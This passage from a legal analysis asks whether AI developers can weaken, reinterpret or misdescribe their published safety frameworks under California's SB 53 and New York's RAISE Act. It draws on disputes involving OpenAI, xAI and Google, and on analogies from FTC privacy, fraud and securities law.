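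The state has focused on the Hugging Face attack. In late September, the Attorney General subpoenaed OpenAI as part of a formal investigation into the company's incidents. The office was also monitoring the industry's compliance with California law more broadly (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). It sued in November, and the complaint's opening pages describe the testing of experimental models, not the release of GPT-5.3-Codex.

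### How does reinterpretation differ from revision?

OpenAI's defence shows that a developer can narrow a commitment by interpreting it less strictly, without changing the text. For a company that wants to avoid a safeguard, this has two advantages over an amendment.

First, reinterpreting a framework may require no disclosure. The 30-day rule applies to modifications, and a company that says its framework always had the meaning it now claims denies that it has modified anything. OpenAI did publish its interpretation, on the same day as the safety report, but another company could keep its interpretation private until someone accused it of a breach.

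Second, a reinterpretation can excuse past conduct, such as a release, that a later amendment could not. An amendment changes what a company must do from now on, but a reinterpretation, if correct, means the company never had the obligation.

Other developers have also read their commitments narrowly. Gallagher reports that a week after xAI set its 50 per cent limit on dishonesty in August 2025, it released a coding model that scored 71.9 per cent. xAI argued that the limit did not apply because the model was designed for coding. SB 53 was not yet in force, but a developer could make the same argument under a compliance framework that does not specify which models a limit covers.

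Google's case in February 2026 was partly a factual dispute. Google had promised new evaluations when an update brought a "material increase in performance". An updated reasoning mode for Gemini 3 then scored 84.6 per cent on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google told the Midas Project that its existing evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro applied because the new mode ran on that model, and later added that it had carried out further safety evaluations. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, which led Gallagher to suspect that the new mode had been running on a different model. An investigator could determine from Google's records which model it ran on without deciding what the promise meant.

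A court would not have to accept a developer's account of what it intended. The public can read only the text, so a meaning the developer never expressed should carry little weight. Courts often resolve ambiguity in a contract against the party that drafted it, and a developer drafts its framework alone. The developer could answer that a penalty requires fair warning of what the law forbids, but that argument is less persuasive when the developer wrote the unclear rule and could have clarified it at any time.

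OpenAI's earlier behaviour would be better evidence than its later explanation. It had already treated other models as High risk for biology, so its records should show whether it prepared misalignment reports for those models. If it had prepared such reports without first finding long-range autonomy, its February interpretation would look new. If it had never done so, and its staff had discussed the autonomy condition before GPT-5.3-Codex existed, the interpretation would look genuine, though not necessarily correct.

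The Attorney General could also argue that a new interpretation is a material modification. If readers would reasonably have understood the old text to require a safeguard, a written announcement that it does not require one changes the company's documented protocols. On that view, OpenAI had until 7 March to publish a modified framework with a justification, because it issued its note on 5 February. OpenAI would reply that explaining a text does not change it. A court would first have to decide what the original words meant.

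Similar disputes could arise under OpenAI's current compliance framework, the Frontier Governance Framework. In July, Johnston pointed out that the Preparedness Framework's highest cybersecurity threshold refers to a model that can find and exploit previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels". He was unsure whether the flaws used against Hugging Face were serious enough to meet that threshold. The Frontier Governance Framework uses the same phrase to define its top cybersecurity tier.

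## Can an openly published weakening be a false or misleading statement?

A developer can follow its own amendment procedure, publish a weaker framework with a justification, and then release a model that the old framework would have held back. The release complies with the framework in force, whether changes take effect on adoption or on publication, so the Attorney General has no claim under the adherence duty. Any penalty would have to be based on the misstatement rule.

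### What does the misstatement rule forbid?

The California Legislature wrote the rule as two prohibitions and an exception:

- *Risk and its management.* No frontier developer, large or small, may make a "materially false or misleading statement" about the catastrophic risk that its frontier models pose or about how it manages that risk.
- *The framework.* No large frontier developer may make such a statement about its "implementation of, or compliance with," its framework.
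- *The exception.* Neither prohibition applies to a statement that the developer made in good faith and that was reasonable under the circumstances.

"We test every model for biological risks" is a statement about managing risk, while "We followed our framework when we released this model" is about compliance. A disclosed weakening mainly raises questions about risk management, because the company has changed what it does about a danger and may never mention compliance.

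New York's rule is the same as California's. The only difference in the New York State Senate's text is that the exception begins "shall not apply" instead of "does not apply". A large frontier developer can owe a penalty for breaking either prohibition, because the penalty clause refers to the whole subdivision that contains them. The law firm Davis Polk says New York's act provides no enforcement against frontier developers for misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but that is right only for smaller developers.

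According to the National Law Review, the original RAISE Act barred developers from "knowingly" making false or materially misleading statements or omissions in documents they produced under the act. The amended rule does not require proof that the developer knew a statement was false, and it also covers blog posts, interviews and testimony. But it drops the word "omissions", so a company that says nothing about a danger has probably not broken the rule. A company can still break the rule with a half-truth, such as a safety report that lists the four tests a model passed and leaves out the one it failed.

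The falsehood must also be material, which a court would probably judge by asking whether it would matter to an informed reader.

### How far does the good-faith exception reach?

Legislators added the exception to address opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). The rule does not otherwise require dishonest intent, so only the exception protects a developer that makes an honest mistake.

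To rely on the exception, a company must show that its statement was both made in good faith and reasonable. Suppose an engineer tests a filter on an easy sample, and the company then states that the filter blocks 99 per cent of requests for help with biological weapons when the true figure is 90 per cent. If the company believed the figure, it acted in good faith, but whether publishing it was reasonable depends on how carefully a developer should check such a number first. If the company knew about the easy sample, the exception does not apply, however thorough its other checks were.

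A company's belief is harder to establish than a person's. The employee who writes an announcement may sincerely believe something that the engineers know to be false, and neither act specifies whose belief counts. One of California's whistleblower provisions could help establish what a company believes. A large developer must let safety staff report suspected violations anonymously inside the company and must share those reports at least quarterly with its officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses. Once the directors have read a credible report that a public statement is false, the company can hardly repeat the statement in good faith.

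Neither act specifies who must prove good faith. SB 53 sets out what each side must prove when an employee sues over retaliation, but it doesn't do so for the misstatement rule. A court might well place the burden of proof on the developer, because the developer is relying on an exception and holds most of the evidence.

In February, OpenAI replied to the Midas Project that its own framework was ambiguous (Fortune, 2026). This reply shows how a good-faith defence might work. If a court decided that the framework did require the disputed safeguards, OpenAI's assurance that it had complied with the law would have been wrong. The ambiguity would support a claim of good faith, and so would OpenAI's safety report, which explained to readers the basis for the company's position.

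But the exception would protect only OpenAI's claim that it had complied, because the exception is part of the misstatement rule. Neither act excuses a good-faith failure to comply with a framework, so OpenAI could avoid a penalty for the claim and still owe one for the failure itself.

### Why would a disclosed weakening escape the rule?

Suppose a company publishes a framework in January and promises in it, "An outside laboratory will test every model before release." In June, it changes the sentence to "We will test every model before release" and explains truthfully that outside testing cost too much. From then on, its own staff test every model.

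The June sentence is true because it describes what the company now does. The January sentence was not false when the company published it, because it expressed an intention the company had at the time and acted on until June. The later change of mind does not alter that. Deleting a sentence is not a statement, so the deletion cannot be a false statement either.

The revision clause strengthens this argument. If dropping a commitment made the original promise false, a company could not drop even a test that had proved useless without admitting a violation in the document the law requires it to publish. Legislators are unlikely to have intended a revision procedure to work that way.

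The Attorney General could reply that "misleading" is broader than "false", and that customers and employees relied on the January promise. Their disappointment may be justified, but a framework must describe how the developer updates it, so an informed reader knows that its commitments can change. Unless the company gave them a false impression of its practices or plans, their disappointment does not show that it misled them.

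The developer's argument is sound in this example because everything the company published was true. A company that weakens its framework could still be liable for an untrue statement made before, during or after the change. The evidence would usually be internal, but the state can subpoena it, as the California Attorney General did with OpenAI in September, or hear it from employees. SB 53 newly protects employees who report misleading statements about a framework, and LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* counts this protection as a major success of the law.

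### Can the justification itself be false?

Suppose a company deletes its promise of outside testing and publishes this justification: "In two years, the outside laboratory found nothing that our own tests had missed." In fact, the laboratory had twice found dangerous behaviour that the company's staff had missed. The company ended the outside testing because it delayed each release by three weeks.

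This is a false statement about how the company manages catastrophic risk, and an important one. Singer and colleagues explain that SB 53 is meant to generate evidence about AI risks for later policy. A legislator deciding whether to require outside testing might rely on the company's claim that such testing achieves nothing.

The good-faith exception would not help a company that knew about the laboratory's findings. If the people who approved the justification had never seen those findings, the company would still have to explain why it was reasonable to make a claim about two years of results without checking them.

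The case is harder if the stated facts are true but did not motivate the change. Suppose the laboratory really had found nothing new, but the company would have ended the tests anyway to save time. The company's best reply is that the law requires "a justification", meaning a ground that supports the change, not a statement of motive. Several people usually take part in such a decision, and they may have different reasons.

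That reply is fairly strong if the company wrote only that the laboratory had found nothing new. It is weaker if the company wrote, "We ended the tests *because* they found nothing new." That sentence states the company's reason for acting, and it is false if delay was the only reason anyone considered. If both reasons played a part, giving only the more flattering one would be misleading mainly if the company presented it as the whole explanation.

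A court would probably reject a further argument the Attorney General could make, that a false justification does not count as a justification and so the amendment never took effect. On that argument, the company would be liable for the weakening itself, because every release without an outside test would have broken the old promise. But neither act makes an amendment's validity depend on the quality of its justification. The company would owe a penalty for the false statement, and perhaps another for failing to publish a compliant document, but it would not have to bring the laboratory back. It would have owed no penalty if its justification had instead been that outside tests delayed each release by three weeks.

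### What if the company presents a weakening as a strengthening?

Suppose a company promises to withhold any model that raises novices' success rate in a biological weapons test by at least 10 percentage points. It then changes the figure to 20 points and announces on its blog, "We have adopted a higher safety threshold for biological risk." The sentence is literally accurate, but most readers would conclude that the company had become stricter, when it may now release models it would previously have withheld.

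The statement is misleading because it leads readers to believe the opposite of the truth. The company would reply that its blog post linked to the new framework and the justification, which gave both figures, so anyone interested could see what had changed.

This reply would be somewhat persuasive if the summary were only incomplete, because readers don't expect a blog post to contain every detail. It is much weaker when the summary gives the wrong impression of the change. People read a summary to avoid reading the full document, and those who trusted this one would have no reason to follow the link. The acts also require a developer to publish modifications "clearly and conspicuously", which suggests that legislators wanted readers to notice a change as well as be able to find it.

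The good-faith exception is more useful to a company that makes several changes at once. Suppose the same revision also adds round-the-clock monitoring and a yearly outside audit, and the company announces, "Our new framework is stronger overall." Informed people could disagree about that, so a company that had weighed the changes against each other could defend the claim as honest and reasonable, even if a court disagreed with it. It could not defend the "higher safety threshold" sentence in the same way, because that sentence concerns only the provision it had weakened.

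In a milder case, Anthropic's website made the April revision to its voluntary policy sound less substantive than the changelog did. A developer that described a change to its compliance framework this way could argue that its summary was a fair judgement and that it had disclosed the details.

A claim about compliance can also hide a weakening. A company might announce, "We have met every commitment in our framework for three years," after deleting each difficult commitment shortly before it came due. The claim would be literally true, but readers would take it as evidence that the company had kept to a stable standard. The prohibition on misleading statements about compliance should cover this claim, unless the company also mentioned the deletions.

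In each of these examples, the company could keep its weaker framework and avoid liability by describing it accurately.

### Do older statements become false after a change?

On a web page for business customers, a company states, "A trained reviewer examines every alert about weapons within 24 hours." The statement is true in January. On 1 June, the company amends its framework to allow reviewers 14 days and publishes the new text with an honest justification. The reviewers slow down, but nobody edits the web page.

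The page is now untrue. The company's best reply, based on the word "make", is that it made the statement in January, when it was true, and has made none since. The exception also uses the past tense, protecting a statement that "was made in good faith and was reasonable", and the January statement was both. Neither act expressly requires a company to correct old statements, a subject on which securities law has its own doctrine.

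How well this reply works depends on the kind of statement the company left in place. If a transparency report from January states, "Before release, an outside laboratory tested this model," the sentence remains true after the company ends outside testing because it describes a past event, and readers can see the date. But a court could reasonably treat an undated web page in the present tense as a statement the company is still making, because the company shows it to each new visitor as a description of current practice. SB 53's instruction to construe the act liberally supports that view in California.

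A company that overlooked the page for a few days could probably rely on the exception. After several months, it would have to explain why it had never checked what else it had told customers about alerts. If an employee had pointed out the error and the company had left the page unchanged, it could no longer claim good faith.

In this case the weakening makes the statement false, since the page would have stayed accurate if the reviewers had kept working at the same speed. But the company breaks the rule by leaving the page online, so it can comply by deleting one sentence while the reviewers still take up to 14 days. The rule mainly makes a weakening slightly more troublesome, because the company has to look for similar claims in its sales material, policy pages and job advertisements.

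### What if the company never intended to keep its promise?

In January, a company promises in its framework that it will not release any model in its most dangerous cybersecurity tier until an outside auditor has approved the safeguards. None of its current models is in that tier. The same week, the chief executive approves a memo containing the instruction, "Remove the audit clause before the autumn model." The company removes the clause in August, publishes a justification, and releases the model in September without an audit.

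The company never broke its framework, because it removed the promise before the promise applied to any model. But the January promise was misleading from the start, because by writing "will not release", the company told readers that it intended to wait for an auditor when it had already decided not to. Fraud law has long treated an insincere promise as a false statement, and the misstatement rule is broad enough for a court to do the same. The good-faith exception cannot apply, since a company that publishes a commitment it has decided to abandon is not acting in good faith.

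The company would probably argue that the memo was only a contingency plan and that it did not decide until August. It could add that its framework reserved the right to make changes. The first argument could succeed if other records showed that staff had begun to arrange the audit. The second is weak, because warning readers that a plan might change does not tell them that the company has already decided to change it.

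A disagreement inside the company would not make a promise insincere. Holden Karnofsky spent about a year pushing for the rewrite that removed Anthropic's pause commitment, and during that time Anthropic published a version of its policy that still contained the commitment. SB 53 did not apply to that version, but similar facts could arise under a compliance framework. They would show that a senior employee wanted to drop the promise, not that the company had decided to drop it.

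A private condition is harder to assess, because the company does mean to keep its promise in some circumstances. Suppose it intends to wait for the auditor as long as its competitors do the same, but publishes the promise without that condition. The statement is misleading because readers would expect the company to wait even if a competitor did not. The company could have avoided the problem by including an escape clause.

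New York's rule takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it does not cover an insincere promise made in 2026 unless the company repeats the promise after that date or a court treats a framework that stays online as a continuing statement.

The violation here is the January promise, and the removal in August is evidence of it. The promise would have been just as insincere if the company had forgotten to remove the clause, though perhaps nobody would have found out. Of the five routes to liability, this one is still the most closely tied to the weakening, because the plan to weaken the framework made the promise misleading. It is also the only one that the company can't avoid by being honest when it makes the change. If it had written in August, "We always planned to remove this clause," it would have admitted the violation.

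### What if the new framework does not describe actual practice?

A company's old framework promised that outside experts would spend two weeks attacking each new model's safeguards. The company openly publishes a new version, which says its own staff will spend two weeks doing so. In practice, the staff run an automated script overnight.

The company has been honest about replacing the outside experts but not about what replaced them. If it never planned to have its staff do the two weeks of work, the new promise was insincere. If it did plan to, but the staff later took a shortcut, the company made a sincere promise and broke it. In that case, the framework would become misleading once the company knew about the shortcut and still presented the text as a description of its testing.

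The company's best reply is that a framework sets out protocols for the future and does not report on what has happened. On this view, the overnight script breaches the adherence duty, and the Attorney General should not be able to treat every breach as a misstatement too. This argument has some force because the legislatures listed breaches and misstatements as separate grounds for a penalty. But a company usually makes further statements when it releases a model. If it says in its transparency report that staff tested the safeguards "as our framework requires", it is making a direct and false claim about compliance.

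The good-faith exception might protect managers who honestly believed their staff's reports, provided they had reasonable ways to check them. It would not excuse the failure to do the testing. The Attorney General would therefore have an easier case under the adherence duty and might add the misstatement claim mainly to seek a second penalty.

The state's November suit against OpenAI also concerns a gap between assurances and practice. In the press release *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the Attorney General's Office alleged that OpenAI "misled and endangered the public" by testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. The suit rests on other laws, and the difference matters because the misstatement rule covers misleading the public but not endangering it. A company that endangers the public and describes the danger accurately does not break that rule.

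The company with the overnight script could also end its liability by weakening the framework again to say "An automated script tests each model overnight" and giving an honest reason for the change. The text would then match the practice. It could instead promise "appropriate testing", which would be hard to breach or to prove false. How vague a framework may be depends on the requirements for its minimum content, not on the misstatement rule.

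### Do any of these routes catch the weakening itself?

One way to find out is to leave each weakening in place and change only what the company said about it:

| Weakening | A candid statement that would avoid liability |
|---|---|
| Outside tests end | "The tests delayed each release by three weeks." |
| Threshold rises from 10 to 20 points | "We may now release models that we would previously have withheld." |
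| Reviewers get 14 days to examine an alert | "A trained reviewer examines every alert within 14 days," in place of the old sentence |
| Audit clause disappears before it applies | "We plan to remove this clause before our autumn model," published in January |
| An overnight script replaces outside experts | "An automated script tests each model overnight." |

None of the five routes would then leave a false or misleading statement, although every safeguard would be just as weak. The misstatement rule penalises a company for misrepresenting its standards, not for lowering them. The disclosure-only reading is correct on this point, provided the company is honest about its plans both when it makes the original promise and when it withdraws it.

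Having to be candid may still lead some companies to keep a safeguard. A company that has to write "We may now release models that we would previously have withheld" may face questions from customers, employees and legislators that a vaguer announcement would have avoided. But that pressure comes from readers, and if they don't object, the Attorney General can't use the rule to add any.

A weakening could lead more directly to liability if it makes a general safety claim false. Suppose a company's framework states, "Our safeguards keep the risk of biological misuse low," and the claim depends mainly on a filter. The company removes the filter and truthfully announces the removal, but leaves the sentence in place. That claim may now be false because the filter is gone. If so, the company would have to restore the filter, replace it with a similarly effective safeguard, or withdraw the claim.

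The good-faith exception would give the company some protection, since "low" is a matter of judgement and the company might have new evidence that the filter made little difference. It could not rely on the exception if its own tests showed that the model was dangerous without the filter.

The company could still remove the filter without violating the misstatement rule if it deleted the sentence telling the public that the risk was low, because neither act requires a developer to claim that its models are safe. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that SB 53 prescribes no particular standards for disclosures and only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they assess, mitigate and manage catastrophic risks.

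## How does other law treat a company that changes a published promise?

Companies changed published promises long before AI developers did, and American privacy, fraud and securities law can apply when they do. None of the leading cases concerns a safety framework, but they matter because a court with no precedent on SB 53 will look to familiar ones, and because SB 53 leaves other law in force. The Attorney General may therefore have a claim against a developer even when an honest, published weakening of its framework breaks neither the adherence duty nor the misstatement rule.

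### Can a company apply a new privacy policy to old data?

Gateway Learning sold "Hooked on Phonics" reading products to parents through its website. The company promised in its privacy policy not to sell, rent or loan customers' personal information without their explicit consent, and never to give anyone information about children under 13. In April 2003 it began renting customers' names, addresses, phone numbers and purchase histories to marketers, along with their children's age ranges and gender. On 20 June it posted a new policy that allowed it to share customers' contact details with "reputable companies". Until 1 July it kept renting out information it had collected under the old policy, and it earned about $4,608 from the rentals in all.

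The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a federal ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. Its complaint, *In the Matter of Gateway Learning Corp* (2004), charged Gateway with breaking its promise not to share customers' personal information. Gateway had begun renting out the information two months before its new policy appeared, and the FTC did not treat the revision as an excuse. A developer that breaks its framework and then amends it is in much the same position.

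Gateway had also promised to notify customers of material changes, either on its site or by email. It posted the new policy on the site, but the FTC did not accept this as notice because nothing there indicated that the policy had materially changed or which parts were different. The FTC's position is useful authority on SB 53's requirement to publish a modified framework "clearly and conspicuously". A developer that replaces the old text without comment has arguably not met that requirement, even though anyone can read the new version.

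The most relevant charge here was that Gateway acted unfairly by applying the new policy to information it already held. Howard Beales, the head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, said, "You can change the rules but not after the game has been played" (FTC press release, July 2004). Under the FTC's test, a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. The injury in this case was unwanted mail and telemarketing calls. According to the FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment* (2004), the remedy barred Gateway from sharing information it had collected before 20 June 2003 unless the customer actively agreed, and the same rule would apply to any later material change. Gateway could still offer new customers worse terms.

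No court tested this theory in Gateway's case because the company settled without admitting a violation. The FTC issued its final order in September 2004, and the agency still relies on the case. In February 2024, FTC staff warned companies that want more data for training AI against quietly rewriting their privacy policies to get it. They cited Gateway and a 2023 action against a genetic testing company that had retroactively widened the range of businesses it could share customers' data with. The warning is a nonbinding blog post about changes that are both "surreptitious" and "retroactive". A developer that follows SB 53's revision rules would not be changing its framework surreptitiously, and it is doubtful that "retroactive" describes a change to a safety framework.

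### Who relied on the old safety framework?

Gateway's customers had handed over their data on stated terms and could not take it back. Gateway changed the bargain after they had performed their part when it applied new terms to that data. But the public that a safety framework protects has made no bargain with the developer. Someone who would die in an attack with an AI-designed pathogen may never have used the company's model or heard of its framework. That person gave up nothing in return for the original framework, so the company keeps nothing of theirs when it publishes a weaker one.

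This difference makes it hard to say when a change to a framework is retroactive. A developer might promise to withhold any model that raises novices' success in a weapons test by at least 10 percentage points. It might then train a model that raises it by 14 points, change the threshold to 20, publish the change with an honest justification, and release the model. The change looks retroactive because the company already knew the test result, but the promise concerned releases, and the company had not yet released the model. Under the Gateway theory, an objector would also need to have handed something over in reliance on the 10-point threshold.

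Requiring consent would not work for safety frameworks either. Gateway could apply its new terms to a customer's old data with that customer's consent. An AI developer cannot ask everyone whom a model might endanger, so someone would have to consent on their behalf. A regulator could do this, but neither California nor New York gave one that role.

The public's moral claim is not necessarily weaker than that of Gateway's customers. Parents who distrusted Gateway could have bought reading lessons elsewhere, but nobody can opt out of a catastrophe. The FTC's unfairness test covers only injuries that people could not reasonably have avoided. The FTC could therefore try to argue that removing a vital safeguard is unfair even without an exchange. But it would have to show that the removal was *likely* to cause substantial injury. That was easy for telemarketing calls, which had already happened,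 but it would be very hard for a terrible disaster that will probably never happen.

Some people do give a developer something in reliance on its safety promises. Customers sign contracts, investors buy shares, and researchers turn down other jobs, as critics of Anthropic's rewritten policy pointed out. These people are closer to Gateway's customers, and the rest of the older law mostly protects people like them. It compensates them for their own losses but doesn't usually restore the public's safeguard.

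### When is a withdrawn promise fraud?

Section 1710 of California's Civil Code defines deceit to include "a promise, made without any intention of performing it". In the leading modern case, *Lazar v. Superior Court (Rykoff-Sexton, Inc.)*, Justice Werdegar (1996) recounted Andrew Lazar's allegations against his former employer. Lazar was president of his family's restaurant equipment company in New York when Rykoff-Sexton recruited him to work in Los Angeles. He was reluctant to move his family, so he asked for assurances. The company told him that his job would be secure as long as he performed well and that his pay would rise quickly. When he asked for a written contract, it answered that "our word is our bond". According to Lazar, Rykoff was already planning a merger that would eliminate his position. He moved in 1990, did well, and lost the job two years later.

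The California Supreme Court held that these facts, if true, amounted to fraud. It did not decide whether they were true, because the case had not reached trial. The court reasoned that a promise implies an intention to keep it, so a person who promises without that intention misrepresents a fact, namely their state of mind. That reasoning supports applying SB 53's misstatement rule to a developer that publishes a commitment it has already decided to delete.

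The same body of law protects a developer that changes its mind. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1902. False Promise*, a standard jury instruction, comes with a note quoting the rule that an honest declaration of intention is not fraud just because the speaker fails to carry it out. Failure to perform does not prove that the promise was insincere, and a plaintiff with no other evidence "will never reach a jury". An amendment that removes a safeguard is even weaker evidence, since the company may have followed the promise until withdrawing it. The Attorney General would need something like an internal memo from the time of the promise showing that the company did not intend to keep it.

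Fraud is also harder to prove than a violation of the misstatement rule. Lazar had to allege that Rykoff knew its statements were false and meant him to rely on them, that he justifiably did so, and that he suffered damage as a result. A researcher who left a secure job because a developer promised outside testing of every model could try to bring the same claim, but she would have two problems that Lazar did not. Her reliance would be harder to justify because the framework would have included notice that its terms could change, and she would have to put a dollar amount on the harm of working for a company that is less careful than she expected.

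Lazar's employer, Rykoff, relied on an earlier decision, *Hunter v. Up-Right* (1993), that is in some ways closer to a disclosed weakening. A supervisor falsely told a welder that the company had decided to eliminate his position, and the welder resigned. The court found no fraud because the employer could have dismissed him openly and had merely used a lie to get the same result. In *Lazar*, Werdegar distinguished *Hunter* because Rykoff had no power to make Lazar leave New York.

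A developer that invents a flattering reason for an amendment resembles the welder's employer. Because the developer was free to make the same amendment for an honest reason, a person suing for fraud would struggle to show that the lie made any difference. SB 53 does not require the Attorney General to show that the lie made a difference, so its misstatement rule treats false justifications considerably more strictly than the older law does.

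### Must a company tell investors when a statement goes out of date?

Google, Meta and Microsoft have public shareholders, as Anthropic has had since its offering in November 2026. Federal securities law forbids these companies to mislead shareholders about material facts. A company may generally stay silent even about important developments, unless a specific rule requires it to disclose them or silence would make its earlier statements misleading.

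Courts have argued about how far that last exception goes. In *Stransky v. Cummins Engine Company Inc* (1995), the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court based in Chicago, distinguished two duties that litigants often confuse. A *duty to correct* arises when a company believed its statement about past or present facts but later learns that it was false from the start. A *duty to update* would arise when a statement was sound at the time but later events made it untrue. The court accepted the duty to correct but declined to adopt the duty to update.

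A company that had unknowingly overstated a safety filter's success rate would have to correct the figure. If an amendment later gave reviewers more time to examine alerts, the company would have to revise an old web page about response times only where the court recognised a duty to update. Many courts consider such a duty for as long as a statement remains "alive" in the minds of reasonable investors, but *Duties to Correct and Update* (Mendelsohn and Brush, 2015) notes that the Seventh Circuit is the major exception.

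Neither view binds a California court interpreting SB 53, but the idea of a live statement is a sensible way to decide whether a company is still "making" a claim it left online. SB 53's 30-day rule is itself a limited duty to update that covers only the framework. The misstatement rule covers the company's other statements.

A warning that terms may change can also protect a company. In 2018 the drug company AbbVie offered to buy back some of its own shares. It announced a preliminary price and number of shares, then corrected both after trading had closed. An investor who had traded between the two announcements sued, and the Seventh Circuit upheld the dismissal in 2020. Simpson Thacher's *Seventh Circuit* (2020) summarises the court's reasoning as being that updating a statement marked "subject to change" is not fraud. A developer could argue that the update procedure in its framework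 is a similar warning. That argument would not protect an insincere promise, because AbbVie's figures really were provisional when it published them.

Developers would probably also cite *Retail Wholesale Union v. Hewlett-Packard Co* (2017), a decision of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. Hewlett-Packard's chief executive, Mark Hurd, had publicly praised the company's high ethical standards and then violated its code of ethics. Shareholders sued the company for fraud, and the court rejected their claim. It regarded the code as a set of aspirations that did not imply every executive was meeting them. It also did not think that publishing a code in line with federal rules could mislead a reasonable investor into believing that every executive was doing so.

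Like Hewlett-Packard's code, a framework is a document that the law makes a company publish, and many frameworks contain aspirations. A shareholder who sued over a sentence such as "We aim to lead the industry in safety" would probably lose. "An outside laboratory will test every model before release" is different because it describes a specific act that either happens or doesn't. More importantly, no statute required Hewlett-Packard to follow its code, so its shareholders had to show that breaking the code turned earlier statements into fraud. Under SB 53, failing to "comply with" the framework is itself a violation, even if the company calls the framework aspirational.

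### What must companies disclose about changes to a code of ethics?

The closest existing counterpart to SB 53's revision rule is a disclosure rule for corporate codes of ethics. Before the energy company Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal in 2001, its board had waived its code of ethics so that its chief financial officer could run partnerships that did business with Enron. Congress responded to this and other scandals with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Section 406 of the Act calls for "immediate disclosure" when a public company changes or waives the code for its senior financial officers.

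The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of public companies, wrote the detailed rules in 2003 and extended them to chief executives. The SEC listed what a code must promote, including honest handling of conflicts of interest, accurate disclosure, internal reporting of violations and accountability for following the code. It let each company decide the specific provisions, compliance procedures and sanctions. SB 53 similarly sets the required topics and leaves the details to the company. Under both sets of rules, a company can change its standards without anyone's approval.

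The current instructions are in Item 5.05 of the SEC's *Form 8-K*, the form on which companies report significant events. They differ from SB 53 on several points:

| | Code of ethics for senior officers | Framework under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Must the company have one? | No, but it must explain why it has none | Yes |
| Must the company follow it? | The disclosure rule imposes no such duty | Yes |
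| Deadline for disclosing a change | Four business days | 30 days |
| Date of the change | Required | Not required |
| Reason for the change | Not required | Required |
| Minor edits | Exempt if technical, administrative or otherwise non-substantive | No justification required if immaterial |
| Waivers | Company must disclose their nature and date, and the officer's name | Not mentioned |
| Keeping the notice available | If posted online, 12 months there and then five years in the company's records | No set period |

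The deadline is the most obvious difference. The 2003 rules gave companies five business days to file the form. The limit is now four, and the SEC's *Final Rule*, a later correction, clarified that this also applies to notices on a company's website. The SEC estimated that a report would take about five hours to prepare and that a typical company would file one every three years. A developer may need longer, because a safety framework is more technical and SB 53 requires a justification as well as a description. But the developer could announce within days that it had dropped a safeguard and publish its full reasons later.

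Requiring the date would also let outsiders see whether a company changed its framework before or after releasing a model, which may take a subpoena to find out under SB 53.

SB 53 has no counterpart to the SEC's rule on waivers. The SEC defines a waiver as the company's approval of a material departure from the code, which leaves the text unchanged. The rule also covers an "implicit waiver", where an executive officer learns of a material departure and the company takes no action within a reasonable time.

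A waiver rule like the SEC's would help outsiders learn when a developer violates its framework. Suppose a framework requires a two-week red-team exercise, the company releases a model without one, and an engineer reports this to the chief executive by email. If two months passed without a reply, the inaction would count as an implicit waiver under such a rule, and the company would have to disclose it. Under SB 53, the company has broken the law but doesn't have to tell anyone, unless saying nothing would make its transparency report incomplete or misleading. SB 53 may have no waiver rule because a developer cannot excuse itself from a statutory duty, so calling the omission a waiver would not make it lawful.

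A waiver rule would be even more useful for escape clauses, since SB 53 doesn't expressly require a developer to announce that it has used one. The SEC's definition would need some changes, because it covers departures from a code, and a company that uses an exception can deny that it has departed from anything. The definition also applies when a company excuses a named officer, so a version for frameworks would have to require the company to name the model instead.

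Even an adapted rule would miss a dispute like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex, because a company that believes its framework never required a safeguard will not report a waiver.

The comparison partly supports and partly weakens the disclosure-only reading. The SEC's rule shows that legislators can let a company rewrite its own standards and ask only for prompt notice. But Congress and the SEC did so by requiring only disclosure, and the SEC pointed out that its rules do not even require a company to have a code. California's legislators copied the notice requirement but added a duty to follow the framework, with a penalty for breaking it. The federal model may change, since the SEC announced in January 2026 that it intended to streamline Regulation S-K, the disclosure rules that include the definition of a code of ethics (Taft Stettinius & Hollister's *SEC Releases Statement on Reforming Regulation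 S-K Disclosure Requirements* (2026)).

### What could other California law add?

Section 5(c) of SB 53 makes the act's duties "cumulative with any other duties or obligations imposed under other law". Under the same clause, the act does not relieve anyone of those other duties or limit existing rights or remedies. A developer that publishes an amendment on day 29 therefore satisfies the revision rule, but that is no defence if the amendment or the conduct that follows it breaks another law. The clause creates no new claims, though, so the Attorney General still has to find a law that the developer has broken.

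The most promising law is California's Unfair Competition Law, which the state already relies on in its November suit against OpenAI. It prohibits business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent, and any one of these is enough.

California's Unfair Competition Law bans "unlawful" business practices, so the Attorney General could use a breach of SB 53, such as a skipped test, as grounds for seeking an injunction. Local prosecutors can also sue under that law, as can people who have lost money or property because of the practice. SB 53 reserves only the "civil penalty described in this section" to the Attorney General, and section 5(c) favours reading that wording narrowly, though a developer would object that only the Attorney General may enforce SB 53. These claims would not work against a developer that weakens its framework and discloses the change, because there is no breach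 of SB 53 to rely on.

"Fraudulent" has a broader meaning here than in *Lazar*. The Attorney General has to show that a practice is likely to deceive the public, but not that anyone relied on it or that the company meant to deceive. SB 53's good-faith exception applies only to its own misstatement rule. A company that made an honest and reasonable mistake about its safeguards could therefore escape a penalty under SB 53 and still face a claim under the Unfair Competition Law. The company would argue that this defeats the purpose of the exception. A court might find that somewhat persuasive, but section 5(c) is a strong counterargument.

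The False Advertising Law is narrower. It covers untrue or misleading statements that a company makes to sell something, if the company knew or should have known this. A framework that appears only on a policy page may not qualify, but a sales page that repeats the framework's promises to business customers probably would. It would not matter whether the promises came from a compliance framework or a voluntary policy.

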